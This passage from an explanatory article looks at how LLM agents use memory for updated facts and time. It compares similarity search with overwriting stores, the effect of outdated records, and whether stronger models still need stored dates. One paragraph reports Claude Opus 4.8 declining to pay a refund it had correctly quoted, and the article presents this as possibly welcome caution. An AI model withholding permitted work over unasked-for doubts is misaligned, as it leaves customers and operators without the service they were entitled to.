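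When the agent used similarity search for memory and GPT-4.1 mini as its model, the latest value was in the prompt in 55 sessions of this kind. The agent acted on that value in 30 of them and did not in the other 25.

The true number of failures may be somewhat lower, because the program that traced values missed some cases in which the agent had used a value in a different format. More importantly, the search often returned old and new values together, without dates. The agent chose the old one, asked the user, or averaged the two. It therefore "ignored" the memory, as Mishra and Mishra describe it, partly because it received two values and had no way to choose between them.

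They compared this search with a store that overwrites old values. The percentages show successful tasks with updated facts in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance:

| Model | Similarity search | Store that overwrites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% / 38% / 37% | 93% / 90% / 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% / 45% / 60% | 100% / 100% / 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% / 95% / 30% | 100% / 100% / 70% |
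| Claude Sonnet 5 (support only) | 75% | 100% |

Removing the old value helped every model. But updates in this test always arrive in order, so it doesn't cover late reports, where overwriting would replace a new value with an old one.

In a separate experiment, Mishra and Mishra added outdated records to the customer-support memories. Success fell most with a store that combined extracted facts with similarity search, dropping 25 points at the higher of two corruption rates. Success with the fact store alone fell by 20 points. The 25-point drop was the only result that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.030). Contradictory and irrelevant records had small effects that could be due to chance. The experiment shows that outdated records can cause wrong actions, but it gives only a rough idea of how often because it covered one subject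 area and only ten sequences of sessions per condition.

A low score can also reflect caution that a shop might well want. Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75% of the updated support tasks when it had the full transcripts, while each of the three main models completed 100%. It quoted the right refund amount but declined to pay it because the only support for the change was its own earlier messages confirming what the customer had said.

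Agents also have to notice the passage of time when nobody mentions it. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models on conversations with time gaps between messages. The models often failed to account for these gaps when deciding whether to call a tool again. Some relied on old results, and others repeated lookups they didn't need. If a program enforces an expiry time on tool results, this decision doesn't depend on the model.

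### Will better models make stored times unnecessary?

Several results suggest that models will need less help with time as they improve. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 largely avoided the confusion between dates seen in the five open-weight models. In *Supersede* (Patel, 2026), leading models scored 100% when the prompt contained the whole history and stated each update explicitly, as in "X is now Y". Given the relevant LongMemEval conversations in full, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 92% of the knowledge-update questions, compared with 82% for the much smaller GPT-4.1 mini. A developer using a strong model may therefore not need elaborate labels or special instructions about which value is newer.

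In all these cases, though, the prompt contained dates or showed the order of events. The results are evidence that better models make better use of times, which is a reason to store the times.

A model cannot infer a date from a prompt that contains no trace of it. If the prompt lists limits of $500 and $200 without dates or any indication of order, even a stronger model has to guess which is in force, as models did with the undated policies in Shen and colleagues' trials. The same is true of other missing information. Without memory, Mishra and Mishra's agents using Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 completed none of the tasks that depended on an earlier session.

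This argument doesn't apply to every prompt, because many contain indirect evidence of time that a model can use, such as a version number, the order of messages, or a remark about setting up utilities in a new apartment. If an agent keeps every conversation with its date and can fit them all in the prompt, a strong model can work out most valid times when it needs them. The developer then doesn't have to extract valid times in advance, but still has to include the conversation dates.

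In Patel's experiment, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 92% to 77% when the agent didn't have the full history and instead read one session at a time, keeping only 300 characters of notes. Asked where a friend called Rachel had moved, it replied that it had no information about Rachel, because its notes no longer mentioned the move. A stronger model reading the notes can't recover an update that the agent left out of them. A 300-character limit is unusually short, but when Patel gave GPT-4.1 mini much longer conversations, increasing the notes to about 7,150 characters didn't help on 25 questions.

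Better models could help most at that earlier stage, when the program decides what to store. A model that correctly turns "last Friday" into 6 March, or links "give back" and "refund" to the same limit, makes the stored times more accurate. That accuracy matters more as models get better at following dates, because they will also follow incorrect ones.
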